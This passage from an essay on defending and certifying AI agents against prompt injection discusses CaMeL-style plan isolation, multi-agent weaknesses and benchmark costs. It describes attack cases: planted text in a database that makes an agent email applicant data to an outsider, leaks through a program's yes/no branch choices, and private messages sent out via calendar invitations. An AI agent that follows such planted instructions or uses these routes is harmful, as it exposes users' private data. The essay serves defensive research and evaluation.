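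*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis, confirms that an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan but can make an answer wrong. In one example without tags, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the program then sends.

Tags that follow only the data can miss information leaked through the program's choice of action. Suppose the program asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and chooses between two actions based on the answer. A planted instruction could tell the model to answer "yes" only if a private note contains a particular fact. An attacker who can see which action the program takes then learns whether the note contains that fact, even though no private text has left the system. One answer reveals little, but twenty could identify one of about a million possibilities (2²⁰). To stop this leak, the interpreter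 would also have to track which private data influenced the program's choice.

### CaMeL agents that give each other instructions

Several agents can be unsafe together even if CaMeL protects each one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three such agents. One read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and a third coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

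The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data, so their programs didn't change. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, and its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, if one agent can call another and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change the system's plan. Certificates for the individual agents would therefore not cover the whole system, much as the IBM 4758's certificate did not cover the software that banks ran on it.

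Their repair gives each agent two inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that its planning model can't see. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. They tested the original and repaired versions of CaMeL on an adaptation of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with the original CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repaired version.

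These results came from the benchmark's fixed attacks, and one model, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The mathematical argument is better evidence than the zero result, but it assumes that the interpreter enforces the separation correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter can miss some indirect influences, including those that affect which branch the program takes.

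### How many tasks the protection costs

CaMeL's main drawback is that the planning model has to decide what to do before it sees any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

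Most failures occurred because a tool's result required a step that the program didn't contain. In others, an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a similar machine or date, and the program continued as if the data were correct. The researchers had not enabled any policies on where data could go. A real assistant would need such policies, which would probably block more tasks.

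Earlier results looked better partly because the tasks were easier to plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required an agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 tasks that all required such a change, with an average of about seven steps across three applications. Each task also included a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's checkout page asking the user to log in first.

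Li and colleagues tested nine defences on these tasks with GPT-4o, an older model, and judged none of them good enough for real use. Some let too many attacks through. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan made agents much less useful, and two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, blocked so many helpful instructions that agents completed almost no tasks. Newer models would probably lose fewer tasks under CaMeL, since the strongest models in Peters-Gill's tests lost the fewest.

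Planning ahead is especially hard for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it can't know in advance what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL whose plans contain branches for different situations. Three agents each completed between 65% and 68% of 60 tasks in at least one of five tries, a generous way to count. Attackers can exploit these branches by altering what the agent sees so that it takes the wrong one.

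CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, as the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. One of their rules is:

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

"AG" means "at every point on every possible path", so the rule requires every direct message to go to a trusted recipient. The software converts the program into a map of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends that path to the planning model, which can write a new program. The check wastes no tool calls, but it may reject safe programs because some paths on the map could never occur.

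A laboratory could examine rules like this one much as it examines firewall requirements, because each rule is precise and either holds or doesn't. It would still have to check that the software labels recipients correctly, since a rule about trusted recipients is useless if an attacker can get their own address labeled as trusted.

### A certificate with more information

Patel asks whether a certificate could include more than the word "certified", such as which requirements the laboratory tested thoroughly. The invented email assistant's certificate could have these entries.

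| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certified state | Digital fingerprints of the system prompt, tool descriptions and permissions, with the model's version number |
| Block on unapproved recipients | The laboratory examined the code and found no way round it |
| Instructions planted in emails | The model tried to follow 6 of 3,000, and the block stopped all 6 |
| Instructions planted in invitations | The model followed none of 300 |
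| Attackers | Two testers, who spent ten days each and rewrote their attacks after each failure |
| Channels not tested | Images |
| Expiry | Six months, or as soon as anything in the certified state changes |

The model did worse on emails, but the evidence about emails is stronger because the testers made ten times as many attempts. If the attempts were independent, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.4% for emails and below about 1% for invitations.

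A certificate with an expiry condition is most useful if the owner can tell when the condition has been met. The status command that Patel recommends for network devices would show this, and cryptographic equipment has had similar indicators for years. For the email assistant, the command would compare the current fingerprints and version number with those on the certificate and list any differences. Ordinary software would have to produce this report, because an attacker might persuade the model to give a false one.

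The command couldn't detect every change. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the customer's software receives only the version number that the developer supplies. A tool can also return hostile text while its description stays the same, as Alibaba Cloud's tool did.

A more detailed certificate would also require vendors to pay for new tests after each significant change, and publishing a list of untested channels would tell attackers where to look. But vendors could test those channels or switch them off before publishing the list, and buyers who never saw it would be just as exposed to attacks through them.

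### Objections

A block on unapproved recipients works whatever the planted instruction says, so it can stop attacks that nobody has thought of. It can still fail if data can leave by another route, and the invented assistant has one. Many calendar services email an invitation to everyone on a new event. The assistant's claims cover changed and deleted events, but not new ones, so a planted instruction could create an event with the attacker as a guest and private messages in the description. The calendar service could then email those messages to the attacker without the assistant using its email tool. Certification can't guarantee that someone will spot such a route, but a tester who followed the private messages through all three tools would have a good chance of finding it.

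Procurement staff may not read the extra detail, a question Patel leaves open. Software could do part of the checking, for example by preventing an assistant from starting if its fingerprints don't match its certificate. But a person would still have to read roughly a page to decide whether untested images matter to their company.

Strict claims could also slow useful products or remove features that people want. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning ahead, because the steps rarely depend on what an email contains. But in one of their example requests, the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information its sender wants. A stranger's text then determines what the assistant looks up, as the user intended. The vendor could leave this feature out or make the user approve every reply. Approval is fairly easy on a desktop computer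 but much harder by voice, and tired users may approve things they shouldn't. A scheme could reasonably require strict limits on sending, deleting and paying, but not on summaries and drafts.

Legal liability might protect people better than any certificate, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the attack and it gives vendors a reason to fix weaknesses that no tester has listed. Drimer and colleagues proposed something similar for card payments. They said that if banks chose options that left a card's data exposed, and terminals couldn't protect the data, the banks' customers should be indemnified against the resulting fraud.

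Incident reports would add evidence about what real attackers do, which laboratory tests can't provide. David C advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Failed tool calls are especially useful to log because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

A precise certificate could make liability easier to enforce. If a log records even one message from the assistant to an unapproved address, the vendor's claim was false, and the victim may not need an expert to explain how the model went wrong. The claims and test results would have to be public, or vendors could use certificates against victims as British banks did. Certification matters most for thefts that victims are unlikely to discover, such as a copied mailbox, because nobody can report or sue over a leak that no one has noticed.
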